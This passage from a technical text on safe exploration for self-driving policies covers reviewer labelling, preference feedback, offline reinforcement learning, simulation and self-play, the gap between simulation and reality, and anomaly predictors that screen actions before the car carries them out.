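If engineers can review only 2,000 of the 10,094 flags and choose them at random, they can expect to include about 19 of the 95 errors. In *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022) propose four criteria for choosing better. They designed these for images of traffic lights, but the criteria could also work for driving segments.

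*Uncertainty* is the entropy of a model's predicted label probabilities $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

With two labels and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 when the model gives each label a probability of 50%, and 0.29 when it gives one label 95%. Choosing samples by high entropy misses cases where the model gives a high probability to the wrong label.

*Diversity* favours segments unlike those the model has already learned from. The model computes $N$ internal features $f_i$ for each segment, and the score is their average distance from the training mean $\mu_i$, in standard deviations $\sigma_i$:

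$$Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

This formula lets opposite deviations cancel, so a segment with one feature at +3 and another at −3 looks ordinary. Using the absolute values of the deviations would fix that.

*Perceptual ambiguity* is the reviewer's own rating, on five levels, of how hard the segment is to label. Rajendran and colleagues advise against discarding everything ambiguous, because that would make the data less varied. *Criticality* combines how bad a mistake would be with how likely it is. The reviewer rates the consequences as negligible, light, severe or fatal, which gives a severity $s$, and then marks any visible factors that could cause the mistake. Each factor $k$ has an exposure value $e_k$ that an expert has set in advance, and the score is

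$$\Big(\sum_k f_k e_k\Big)\, s,$$

where $f_k$ is here 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not. If a fatal mistake counts as 3, and rain and a partly blocked camera have exposure values of 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 2.1. But if the reviewer sees no such factor, the score is 0 even when a mistake would be fatal. Engineers who adopt the formula should give every segment some minimum exposure.

Reviewers can rate a segment's ambiguity and criticality only after seeing it, so two small models learn to predict these ratings for segments no one has reviewed. The proposal then averages all four scores, which first need a common scale because entropy in the example above cannot exceed 1, while the diversity score has no upper limit. Rajendran and colleagues planned an experiment but reported no results.

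Some evidence supports choosing unfamiliar material for review. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, NeurIPS 2024) describes a method that sends a simulated run to review only if it contains enough situations that no reviewed run has contained. On a simulated control task, this method worked better with about 1,950 reviews than random or entropy-based selection did with 2,000. Engineers should still use some reviews on randomly chosen flags, which allow an unbiased estimate of how many errors remain among the others.

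### Verdicts, ratings and preferences

A single verdict per segment is quick to give, but the policy can't learn from it what the driver should have done instead, so Waymo's labellers rate alternative paths. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12, and the labeller picks three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Labellers can deduct more when several faults occur together.

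These rules can favour the wrong action if raters apply them mechanically. If the law makes no exception for a stopped lorry, passing it across the solid line loses 2 points and scores 8, while waiting behind it loses 1 point for inefficiency and scores 9. A collision with no other fault would also score 8, although a sensible rater would presumably give it a lower score.

To score a policy, Xu and colleagues compare its planned path with the three rated ones after 3 and 5 seconds. A rated path with score $s$ contributes

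$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and the $\tau$ values are tolerances. At 3 seconds and 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 m and 1 m. A plan 1.2 m to the side of a path rated 10 therefore gets 6.3 points. The best of the three contributions counts at each time, and the final score is the average over both times, but never less than 4. Because of this minimum, a plan that ends in a crash can get the same score as a harmless one that happens to be far from all three rated paths.

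Ratings can also serve as a reward. Two of the systems that Xu and colleagues tested used similar language models and reinforcement learning. The one rewarded with the rater-based score reached 7.99, and the one rewarded for staying close to the recorded path reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues mainly credit the reward for the first system's larger gain from reinforcement learning, but the systems also differed in their training data and in how they learned to reason about a scene.

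A *preference* is easier to give than a rating, because the reviewer only says which of two segments is better. But people may prefer a smooth, fast drive that took an unacceptable risk. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier system on these grounds, because it learned people's preferences in driving style without explicitly considering safety. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask two separate questions: which segment does the task better, and is each one safe? Their method gives each segment $\sigma$ the score

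$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy that copies all the data and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The score is high if the new policy $\pi$ is more likely than the copying policy to take the segment's actions. Training fits the preferences, subject to a constraint that safe segments should score above average and unsafe ones below.

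Gong and colleagues tested this with human labels on two simulated driving tasks.

| Feedback and method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences plus separate safety labels | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% |
| Learned reward and cost models | 70% | 55% |

Separate safety labels gave the best results, but the test was small. If each figure comes from 30 drives, as the description suggests, the difference between 87% and 80% is two drives. The best policy still drove unsafely in about one drive in seven.

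Safety labels alone are not enough either. On three other simulated driving tasks, where a script supplied the labels, a policy that simply copied the safe segments stayed well within the cost limit but averaged a reward of only 0.08, on a scale where the best recorded result is 1. Gong and colleagues' method also stayed within the limit and reached 0.27.

### Learning a cost function from labels

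Engineers can also use the labels to learn the cost $c_t$, so that the learner can estimate it for driving that nobody has reviewed. In Chirra and colleagues' method, the reviewer watches a whole run and then marks each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. It is then hard to work out which steps were unsafe. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of the steps' probabilities of being safe. For 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is below 1%, and training on such small numbers was unstable.

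Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment. If a given kind of step appears $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones, the estimated probability that it is safe is

$$\hat p=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b},$$

and the learned cost is 1 if this is below one half. Suppose that waiting at a junction appears in 40 safe segments and in 60 that are unsafe because of something else. Its estimate is 0.4, so the learner treats waiting as dangerous. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, provided that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The learned cost can then be too high but never too low, and a policy that meets the risk budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. This guarantee also assumes that the labels cover every situation.

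If the estimated cost of a situation is too high, it tends to stay too high, because the policy avoids the situation and the reviewer never sees new examples that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the policy keeps entering the situation and the error gets corrected, which is fine in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

In three simulated driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking into oncoming traffic), the method's rate of unsafe events was comparable to that of a learner that knew the true cost, and far lower than that of one that only maximised reward. These tests used a separate label for every step, because the untrained policy drove so badly that any longer segment would have been unsafe. Depending on the scenario, this took about 2,900 to 6,200 runs of 100 steps each, or 290,000 to 620,000 labels. At one second per label, a person would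 need roughly 80 to 170 hours per scenario. A script did the labelling, so the results don't show how human error would affect the method.

Some human error should average out. If reviewers miss an unsafe step 10% of the time, its $\hat p$ is 0.1 and its cost is still 1. But if most reviewers consider tailgating normal and approve it 60% of the time, its cost becomes 0. Averaging also needs many similar examples. If the logs contain only one solid-line crossing, a single reviewer decides its cost.

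Reviewers may also disagree about when the danger began. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, asked 100 volunteers to watch recordings of a simulated agent and say when they would stop it. They model the probability of stopping as

$$P(\text{stop})=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\Big),$$

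where larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe a more cautious person. With $\alpha=1$ and a certain collision of cost 1 five steps away, the probability is 28% for $\gamma=0.8$ and 60% for $\gamma=0.98$. In three of the four recordings that they plot, the model approximated the volunteers' stopping times well. Two competent reviewers can therefore mark different steps as the start of the same error.

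*TraCeS* (2025) is a newer attempt to infer, from one label per run, which steps were unsafe. Gong and colleagues avoid the need for this inference by training the policy directly on the labels, without a separate cost model.

### What reviewer errors do to the data

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of real errors and mislabels 2% of correct segments as erroneous. Of the 10,094 flagged segments, 9,999 are correct, so the erroneous set will contain about 200 correct segments and about 85 real errors. About 70% of the set is then correct driving.

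More reviewers can help, depending on how engineers combine their verdicts. The table assumes that all reviewers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Rule for calling a segment erroneous | Real errors caught | Correct driving condemned | Real errors approved | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 85 | 200 | 10 | 10,094 |
| Two reviewers must both condemn it | 77 | 4 | 18 | about 10,400 |
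| Either of two reviewers can condemn it | 94 | 396 | 1 | about 19,900 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 92 | 12 | 3 | about 20,600 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree that a sample is an error prevents nearly all false alarms and adds little work, because the second reviewer only checks the samples that the first labeled as errors. But it misses 18 real errors, in addition to the 5 that the detector never flagged. Adding a third reviewer gives a much better balance between false alarms and missed errors, for about twice the work.

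When reviewers wrongly label a correct segment as an error, the policy loses an example of useful behaviour, and the anomaly predictor learns to treat that behaviour as dangerous and may block it during exploration. The 200 segments mislabelled this way are unlikely to be a random sample of correct driving, since reviewers will probably mislabel a solid-line crossing or a tight merge far more often than ordinary lane-following. When reviewers miss an error, it becomes an example for the policy to imitate.

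Which mistake is worse depends on what the engineers do next. If a later filter will block dangerous actions, a few imitated errors may be tolerable. The 18 lost examples of danger matter more if the anomaly predictor is the main protection. Engineers can also use a different rule for each dataset. They can train the policy on segments that both reviewers approve, train the predictor on segments that both reject, and leave out the rest.

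### Checking the reviewers

Simple agreement is a misleading measure when errors are rare. Someone who approved every flag without looking would be right 99% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two independent reviewers with the error rates above would agree on 96% of the flags, but they would agree on 94.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.26. In *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (2024), two assistants who marked rare risky behaviour on video agreed 99% of the time, but their kappa was 0.48.

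Reviewers may disagree because they are careless, the instructions are vague or the driving is truly ambiguous. Even when they agree, their labels may be wrong. To measure accuracy, engineers can mix segments whose correct labels are known in with the flagged ones. These should include both errors and rare but correct manoeuvres, and the engineers should score the two groups separately. Even if a reviewer labels only 2 of 100 correct test segments as errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Among 10,000 correct segments, that would mean 700 wrongly labelled as errors instead of 200.

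*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of automatic emergency braking, includes something close to a planted test. In 38 recorded events, the outlines that the car's software drew around objects overlapped, which suggests a perception error. The three annotators had explicit instructions to flag such overlaps, but they flagged only 50% to 97% of them, and all three missed one of the events. A miss rate of 10% may therefore be optimistic, even for a clearly defined error.

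The figures in the table above are also less reliable when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 200 false condemnations come from a shared belief that crossing a solid line is always wrong. Requiring two reviewers to agree then leaves about 100 false cases instead of 4. If half of the missed errors can't be seen in the recording, about 5 get through no matter how many people review it.

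If the people who wrote the answers to the planted tests share the labelers' mistaken belief, the tests won't reveal it. Engineers can get a more independent check from simulations with known outcomes, or from software that judges the same segments by different criteria. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), automatic labels for real driving data differed moderately from a person's, in some cases because the person had missed an unsafe situation.

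## Training a first policy from logs and in simulation

After the review, engineers have a large set of approved segments and a small set of erroneous ones. They can train a first policy on the approved segments without any new driving, then let it make its early mistakes in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. The better these two steps work, the less the policy has to learn on the road.

### Copying the recorded driver

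Behaviour cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. The network receives a recorded state $s$ and should give a high probability to the action $a$ that the driver took. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the logged data and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If the policy gave the driver's action a probability of 80%, that sample contributes 0.22 to the loss. At 5% it contributes 3.0. The idea is old: Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, a report from the self-driving company Nuro, trace it to ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive more than 35 years ago.

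The loss is an average over states that the recorded drivers visited, but once the policy is driving, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose it makes an error with probability $e$ at each step in familiar states. In the worst case, the first error takes it into unfamiliar states, where it keeps making errors until the drive ends. In a drive of $T$ steps, a first error at step $t$ then causes $T-t+1$ bad steps. The probability that the first error comes at exactly step $t$ is at most $e$, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

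$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the drive's length. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps and the bound is 180 bad ones. The exact expectation in this worst case is 149. If each error affected only its own step, it would be 0.6. A two-minute drive has 502 expected bad steps, more than three times as many as the one-minute drive.

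Policies that can recover from errors do much better. If undoing an error takes $k$ steps on average, the total number of bad steps is roughly $ekT$, or 12 per minute for $k=20$. In dense traffic, though, 20 steps are two seconds of wrong steering, and the car may hit something before it recovers.

A low loss also doesn't show that the policy responds to the right things. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RAD* that cloned policies may just extend the car's past path, because each second of recorded driving usually resembles the one before. Such a policy predicts steady driving well but is poor at predicting when the car will start to brake.

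One remedy is to collect data in the states that the policy itself reaches. DAgger does this by letting the policy drive, having an expert supply the right action for each state it visits, and adding these examples to the training data. On a road, this would mean letting a flawed policy drive. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a procedure based on DAgger in a simulator to train policies that drive from camera images. This takes less experience than training them with reinforcement learning would.

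### Estimating the value of actions nobody took

Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the recorded drivers. Many of its methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the next state. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those no driver took. The network can only extrapolate the values of these actions, so some estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to pick the ones that are too high.

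Suppose the merging car in Bouton and colleagues' simulation has seven equally good actions, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be 0.135 too high on average. The target passes this error back to the previous step, where choosing the highest estimate adds another error of the same size. If this happens at every step, the total error approaches $0.95 \times 0.135/(1-0.95) \approx 2.6$, in a task where the best possible return is 1.

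*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first term depends mostly on the actions with the highest estimates, and the second is the average estimate for the recorded actions. Minimising the difference pushes high estimates down and the estimates for recorded actions up. For example, suppose the driver braked and the only other action was accelerating. If the estimates are 0.5 for braking and 0.9 for accelerating, the penalty is $0.91\alpha$. If the estimate for accelerating falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to $0.51\alpha$.

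The constant $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If it is close to zero, the overestimates return, and if it is very large, the policy does little more than copy the logged actions. The penalty also applies to good actions that are missing from the logs, not just reckless ones. A policy trained on cautious merges will therefore undervalue a competent merge into a tight gap.

Batch-constrained Q-learning is more direct and only considers actions similar to the recorded ones. Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, used it for what they believed was the first practical demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real vehicle using only recorded real-world data. The vehicle, a small robot, followed lanes marked with tape on a carpet at a target speed of 0.4 m/s. One network learned to predict from camera images how the robot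 would drift within its lane if it kept doing the same thing, and the policy then learned from these predictions.

On a test loop, this policy had an out-of-lane rate of 0.0% in both directions. A second policy, which learned directly from the images in the same dataset, had rates of 3.8% in one direction and 54.2% in the other, where it undershot the first turn and never recovered. The first policy had rates of 7% and 9% on two other loops when the lane markings were damaged. Graves and colleagues had already used some exploration to collect the data, since the recordings came partly from people and partly from a controller that explored within safe limits.

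Cloning and offline reinforcement learning can't harm anyone during training, because no vehicle moves, but they don't guarantee that the policy's first drive will be safe. Testing the policy on recordings held back from training doesn't help much, because those recordings, like the training data, lack the states that the policy's own mistakes would lead to.

### Practice in replayed and reconstructed scenes

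The simplest way to let the policy drive is to replay a log and give the policy control of one car. The other cars can repeat their recorded movements or follow a rule. Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, can use the *intelligent driver model*, which sets each car's acceleration from its speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Replayed cars move realistically until the policy does something the recorded driver didn't, and then they may drive into the policy's car. Rule-based cars brake, but they all follow the same formula.

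Booher and colleagues used Waymax to train a system that chooses among paths proposed by existing imitation models. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the reward and risk of each path. The system discards paths above a risk limit and picks from the rest, or switches to a recovery policy if none remain. It had fewer collisions in Waymax than the imitation model alone, but left the road slightly more often. Nuro also tested it in a real vehicle and described two successful manoeuvres at intersections, but gave no collision or takeover rates.

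Waymax represents traffic as positions and shapes. A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can also produce images. *3D Gaussian splatting* represents a recorded scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can use to render the view from nearby positions. Gao and colleagues, working with the chipmaker Horizon Robotics, trained their policy in such scenes. The policy first learned perception and then copied human drivers, using 2,000 hours of recordings. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense traffic and kept another 337 for testing. If the policy hits something or strays too far from the recorded driver's position or heading, it loses reward and the run ends.

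During the last stage, training alternated between reinforcement learning and more copying. Collisions occurred in 22.9% of test runs with copying alone, 14.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 8.9% with four steps of reinforcement learning for every step of copying, and 12.5% with eight. If each test scene ran once, that is about 77, 48, 30 and 42 collisions. The improvement over copying alone is too large to be chance, but the evidence that four steps are better than eight is weaker. When the team removed the penalty for hitting moving objects, the collision rate was 23.8%, so the extra practice did not make the policy safer than copying alone.

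The test scenes were deliberately risky, so 8.9% is not an estimate for ordinary driving. A more serious limitation is that the other road users repeat their recorded movements and never react. When the car is hit from behind, training makes the policy more likely to accelerate. This is sensible if the vehicle behind can't brake, but a real driver usually would brake, and a policy that speeds up may get too close to the car in front.

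Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParkingWorld*, reconstructed five car parks with 239 spaces and used them to improve an existing parking policy. A person watches the simulated car and can take over. If the car hits something, leaves the area or runs out of time, the simulator returns it to the last saved point, and the person shows how to park from there. Nobody can reset a car this way after a collision on a real road. Training then pairs samples from the failed attempt with samples from the successful correction.

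In 200 simulated trials, the final policy parked successfully 88% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the policy it started from. A version that learned from human interventions without the paired failures reached 72%. All the tests used the same five car parks as the training, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policy would park in unfamiliar ones.

### Learning against copies of itself

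In *self-play*, the policy also controls the surrounding traffic, so the other cars react and their behaviour changes as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way at Apple without any human driving data. It trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single network controls all the road users on a map, up to 150 of them.

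The simulator, Gigaflow, gives each road user its own reward weights so that they don't all drive alike. One driver may put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, while another may run red lights. Each receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or reward weights, so the policy has to work without information about other drivers' intentions.

The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all of them to faults in the benchmark or to other road users. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of the collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In a longer test, it drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But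 the 3 million km figure applies only to simulated traffic in which every car ran the same network with settings that prioritised safety, and the simulator added less noise than in training. The team says that methods for transferring the policy from simulation to reality must come before any claims about the physical world.

A policy that rarely collides with copies of itself may not do as well even in other simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps. With a simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training, but that low collision rate did not carry over to traffic that followed the intelligent driver model. The paper considers varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow does, an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

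Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach for a car they eventually want to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. On one set of CARLA routes, these scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on far less driving, 57 and 630 simulated years. The policy that was better at finishing routes collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it often left the route, got stuck or broke traffic rules.

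Some of these failures came from the reward. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

Self-play can also produce a policy that drives well among copies of itself but confuses people. To prevent this, *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data.

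A learned world model could supply the camera images that Gigaflow lacks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve that generates driving scenes, as an example of what self-play could use. Yu and colleagues plan to train with a model that predicts how the scene will change after each possible action. But a policy trained inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If obstacles tend to vanish from the generated video when the car gets close, the policy can get a high reward by driving at them.

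### What the simulator leaves out

Sisask and colleagues gave their policies the exact position and speed of the 63 nearest objects within 100 m. A real car's sensors miss objects behind walls and sometimes lose track of visible ones. If a car travelling at 50 km/h loses track of a pedestrian for half a second, it is 7 m closer when it detects them again. Gigaflow hides some objects and adds noise to what the policy observes, but its developers say a working system would need much closer modelling of the sensors.

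Friction caused an early problem in the Tartu project. At first, simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. The team then gave each car a hidden friction coefficient $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3, so that a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide. The shortest possible braking distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². From 50 km/h, this is 14 m at the lowest friction in the simulator. On packed snow, where $\mu$ might be 0.3, it is 33 m. A policy trained only within the simulated range has never experienced an Estonian winter road.

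Real cars also don't carry out commands exactly. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complex dynamics. Such *randomisation* helps only if the real car falls within the range the engineers chose.

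People's reactions are harder to randomise because there is no formula for them. Sisask and colleagues ran 63 scenarios in which the same policy drove two cars on course to collide, one on a main road and one on a side road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop line changed who yielded in only one scenario. The copies of the policy had developed their own convention for who goes first, which a human driver with priority would not know.

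Pedestrians in this simulator follow fixed paths and never react to cars. When a pedestrian was already on a crosswalk, the policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. Passing close behind someone works if they always keep walking, but a real pedestrian might step back when a car approaches. Pedestrians do react in Gigaflow, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they and the cyclists move by the same equations as the cars. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals.

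### Measuring the gap

A simulated result is more useful if engineers know how much worse the same policy does in reality. They can measure this by testing the policy in both settings, as Yu and colleagues did with six parking methods. They ran each method 200 times in the simulator and 20 times on a real car.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the car | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
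| Geometric curves | 31.0% | 15% | −16.0 |
| Path search (Hybrid A*) | 55.5% | 35% | −20.5 |
| Imitation | 34.0% | 30% | −4.0 |
| Policy before correction | 68.5% | 55% | −13.5 |
| Human interventions, no paired failures | 72.0% | 65% | −7.0 |
| *ParkingWorld* | 88.0% | 80% | −8.0 |

Every method did worse on the car than in the simulator. If the car were no harder, the chance of all six results declining would be about 1 in 64. The ranking was the same in both settings, so in this case the simulator was a good guide to which method works best. It was less useful for predicting how well each method would work on the car, because the declines ranged from 4 to 20.5 points and no single correction would have fit them all.

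Twenty trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 16 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The safety evidence is weaker still. In *ParkingWorld*, the simulated car collided in 4% of trials, and the driver of the real car noted one near-collision in 20 trials. Collisions and near-collisions are different events, and one case is too few to estimate a rate.

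Agreement between two simulators can't replace a real test. *Instant NuRec* (2026) compares a fast method of reconstructing scenes to NuRec, a slower method from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Five driving policies ranked in the same order with both methods, over 140 scenes with six trials each. This is a good reason to use the faster method, but the two could share errors about tyres or people.

Engineers can also measure parts of the gap separately, which shows what to fix. To test the vehicle model, they can feed the commands from a real drive into the simulator and see how far the simulated car ends up from the real one. At 10 m/s, a speed error of 2% puts it 1 m off after five seconds. To test the images, they can run the car's perception software on real and rendered views of the same place and count the objects it finds in only one.

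To check how well the simulator models people, developers can compare how often drivers yield in the logs and in the simulator. But the logs mostly show reactions to normal driving. They contain the least evidence about how people react to an odd manoeuvre by an automated car, which is the part of the gap between simulation and reality that matters most for exploration.

### The switch to live learning

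A policy trained offline often performs worse at first when it starts to learn from its own driving. Suppose a recorded action has a true value of 0.8, but conservative training has left its estimated value at 0.3. The car then tries an action with a true value of 0.5, and the estimate for that action soon becomes accurate. Because 0.5 is higher than 0.3, the policy switches to the worse action and keeps choosing it until the estimate for the recorded action rises.

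Estimates that are too high are more dangerous. The policy chooses the action that offline training overrated and learns its true value from the outcome, which on a road could be a collision.

Several remedies address the estimates directly. Engineers can raise any estimate that is lower than the return the recorded driver actually got, which would lift the 0.3 in the example to about 0.8. They can also let the offline policy drive unchanged for a while and update only the value estimates, so that these fit the new conditions before they influence any actions. Yu and colleagues used *layer normalisation*, which keeps the network's internal features $\hat h$ on a fixed scale. With final-layer weights $w$ and offset $b$, this ensures that

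$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat h\rVert + |b|,$$

so the estimates can't grow without limit as long as the weights stay small. They can still be wrong within that range.

Other remedies keep the policy from changing too fast. Gao and colleagues used *proximal policy optimisation*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, for example, there is no incentive to raise a probability of 10% above 12%. Their mix of reinforcement learning and copying has a similar purpose, because training on recorded driving keeps pulling the policy back towards human behaviour.

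Yu and colleagues found that their policy could also get worse after reaching a peak, though it stayed better than the policy it started from. They suspect that human corrections, made with a mouse and keyboard, came to dominate the training data. The latest version of a policy is therefore not always the best one to use.

Live trials also need a way to stop and restart. In *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*, Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024) end a trial when the car reaches a state that is too unfamiliar. They measure unfamiliarity by training one network to reproduce the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The trained network's error becomes small in states that the car visits often, so a large error indicates a new state. When a trial ends, a conventional rule-based system drives the car back to a starting point from which it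 is likely to meet some new situations, but not too many.

Before live exploration begins, engineers should work through the following steps, with the first live trials on a closed course:

- Test the policy by letting it drive in simulation, since a low loss on recorded data doesn't show how it handles its own mistakes.
- Test it in traffic that follows a different model from the one it trained with.
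- Lower the friction, delay the commands and remove detected objects at random, and record the point at which the policy starts to fail.
- Watch the runs with the highest rewards as well as the failures, to catch tricks like driving around a red light.
- Run the policy and at least two others both in the simulator and on the closed course, and compare the rankings and the size of each decline.
- List the situations in which the policy prefers an action that is rare in the logs. These are where its value estimates are least reliable.
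- Update the value estimates on data from the unchanged policy before allowing the policy itself to learn.
- Keep logged driving in the training data and limit how far each update can change the policy.
- Decide in advance what ends a trial, who or what drives the car back, and where the next trial starts.
- Save the offline policy and set a rule for returning to it. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the rule could be five failures in a batch of 20 trials. This would give a false alarm in about 4% of batches and catch a drop to 70% in about three batches out of four.

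## Using predicted anomalies to restrict exploration

Once live trials begin, the policy proposes actions that neither the logs nor the simulator covered well. An anomaly predictor scores an action before the car carries it out, so the system can allow the action, replace it or call for help. A screening detector scores driving that has already happened, which is too late to prevent a collision.

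### Building the predictor

In the scheme of Rajendran and colleagues, the predictor draws on recent camera frames and states, a model of the environment's dynamics, and the samples that reviewers labelled erroneous. They give no formulas, but one simple way to combine these parts is to roll the dynamics model $f$ forward for each candidate action $a$, assuming that the policy $\pi$ keeps driving afterwards:

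$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a),\qquad \hat s_{t+h+1}=f\big(\hat s_{t+h},\,\pi(\hat s_{t+h})\big).$$

A classifier $g$, trained on the labelled segments, estimates how likely each predicted state is to belong to erroneous driving. The predicted risk of the action is the highest value over the next $H$ steps:

$$\hat\rho(s_t,a)=\max_{1\le h\le H} g(\hat s_{t+h}).$$

Suppose a car is 40 m from a queue at 15 m/s and the proposed action is to hold that speed. Two seconds later it is 10 m from the queue and would have to brake at more than 11 m/s² to stop in time, which is beyond most tyres. If $H$ covers only two seconds, the classifier has to recognise this state as an error although the prediction contains no collision. A longer horizon would include the collision, but the dynamics model's errors grow with every step. If the model underestimates a following car's speed by 1 m/s, its predicted position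 for that car is 2 m off after two seconds, as much as the whole gap in Bouton and colleagues' dense traffic.

Engineers also need to check the classifier's output against outcomes before treating it as a probability. Because errors are rare, they often train the classifier on equal numbers of erroneous and correct samples. If 100 in a million segments of logged driving are erroneous, a score of 0.30 from such a classifier corresponds to a true probability of about 1 in 23,000. Errors are more common during exploration, but nobody knows in advance how much more common.

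Examples can come from a person's blocking decisions as well as from labelled segments. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu and colleagues combined a model that imitates these decisions with a learned dynamics model, to prevent both immediate and more distant catastrophes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) instead uses an ensemble of dynamics models and treats a predicted state as unsafe if the models disagree too much about it. This method needs no examples of errors, but it needs a well-chosen limit on disagreement.

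### Three ways to use the prediction

Rajendran and colleagues propose three rules. In *safe self-exploration*, the car takes whichever action has the lowest predicted risk. In *learning from intervention*, the learner drives and the overseer (they call it the oracle) steps in when needed. In *joint execution*, the learner and the overseer each propose an action, and the one whose action has the lower predicted risk takes control.

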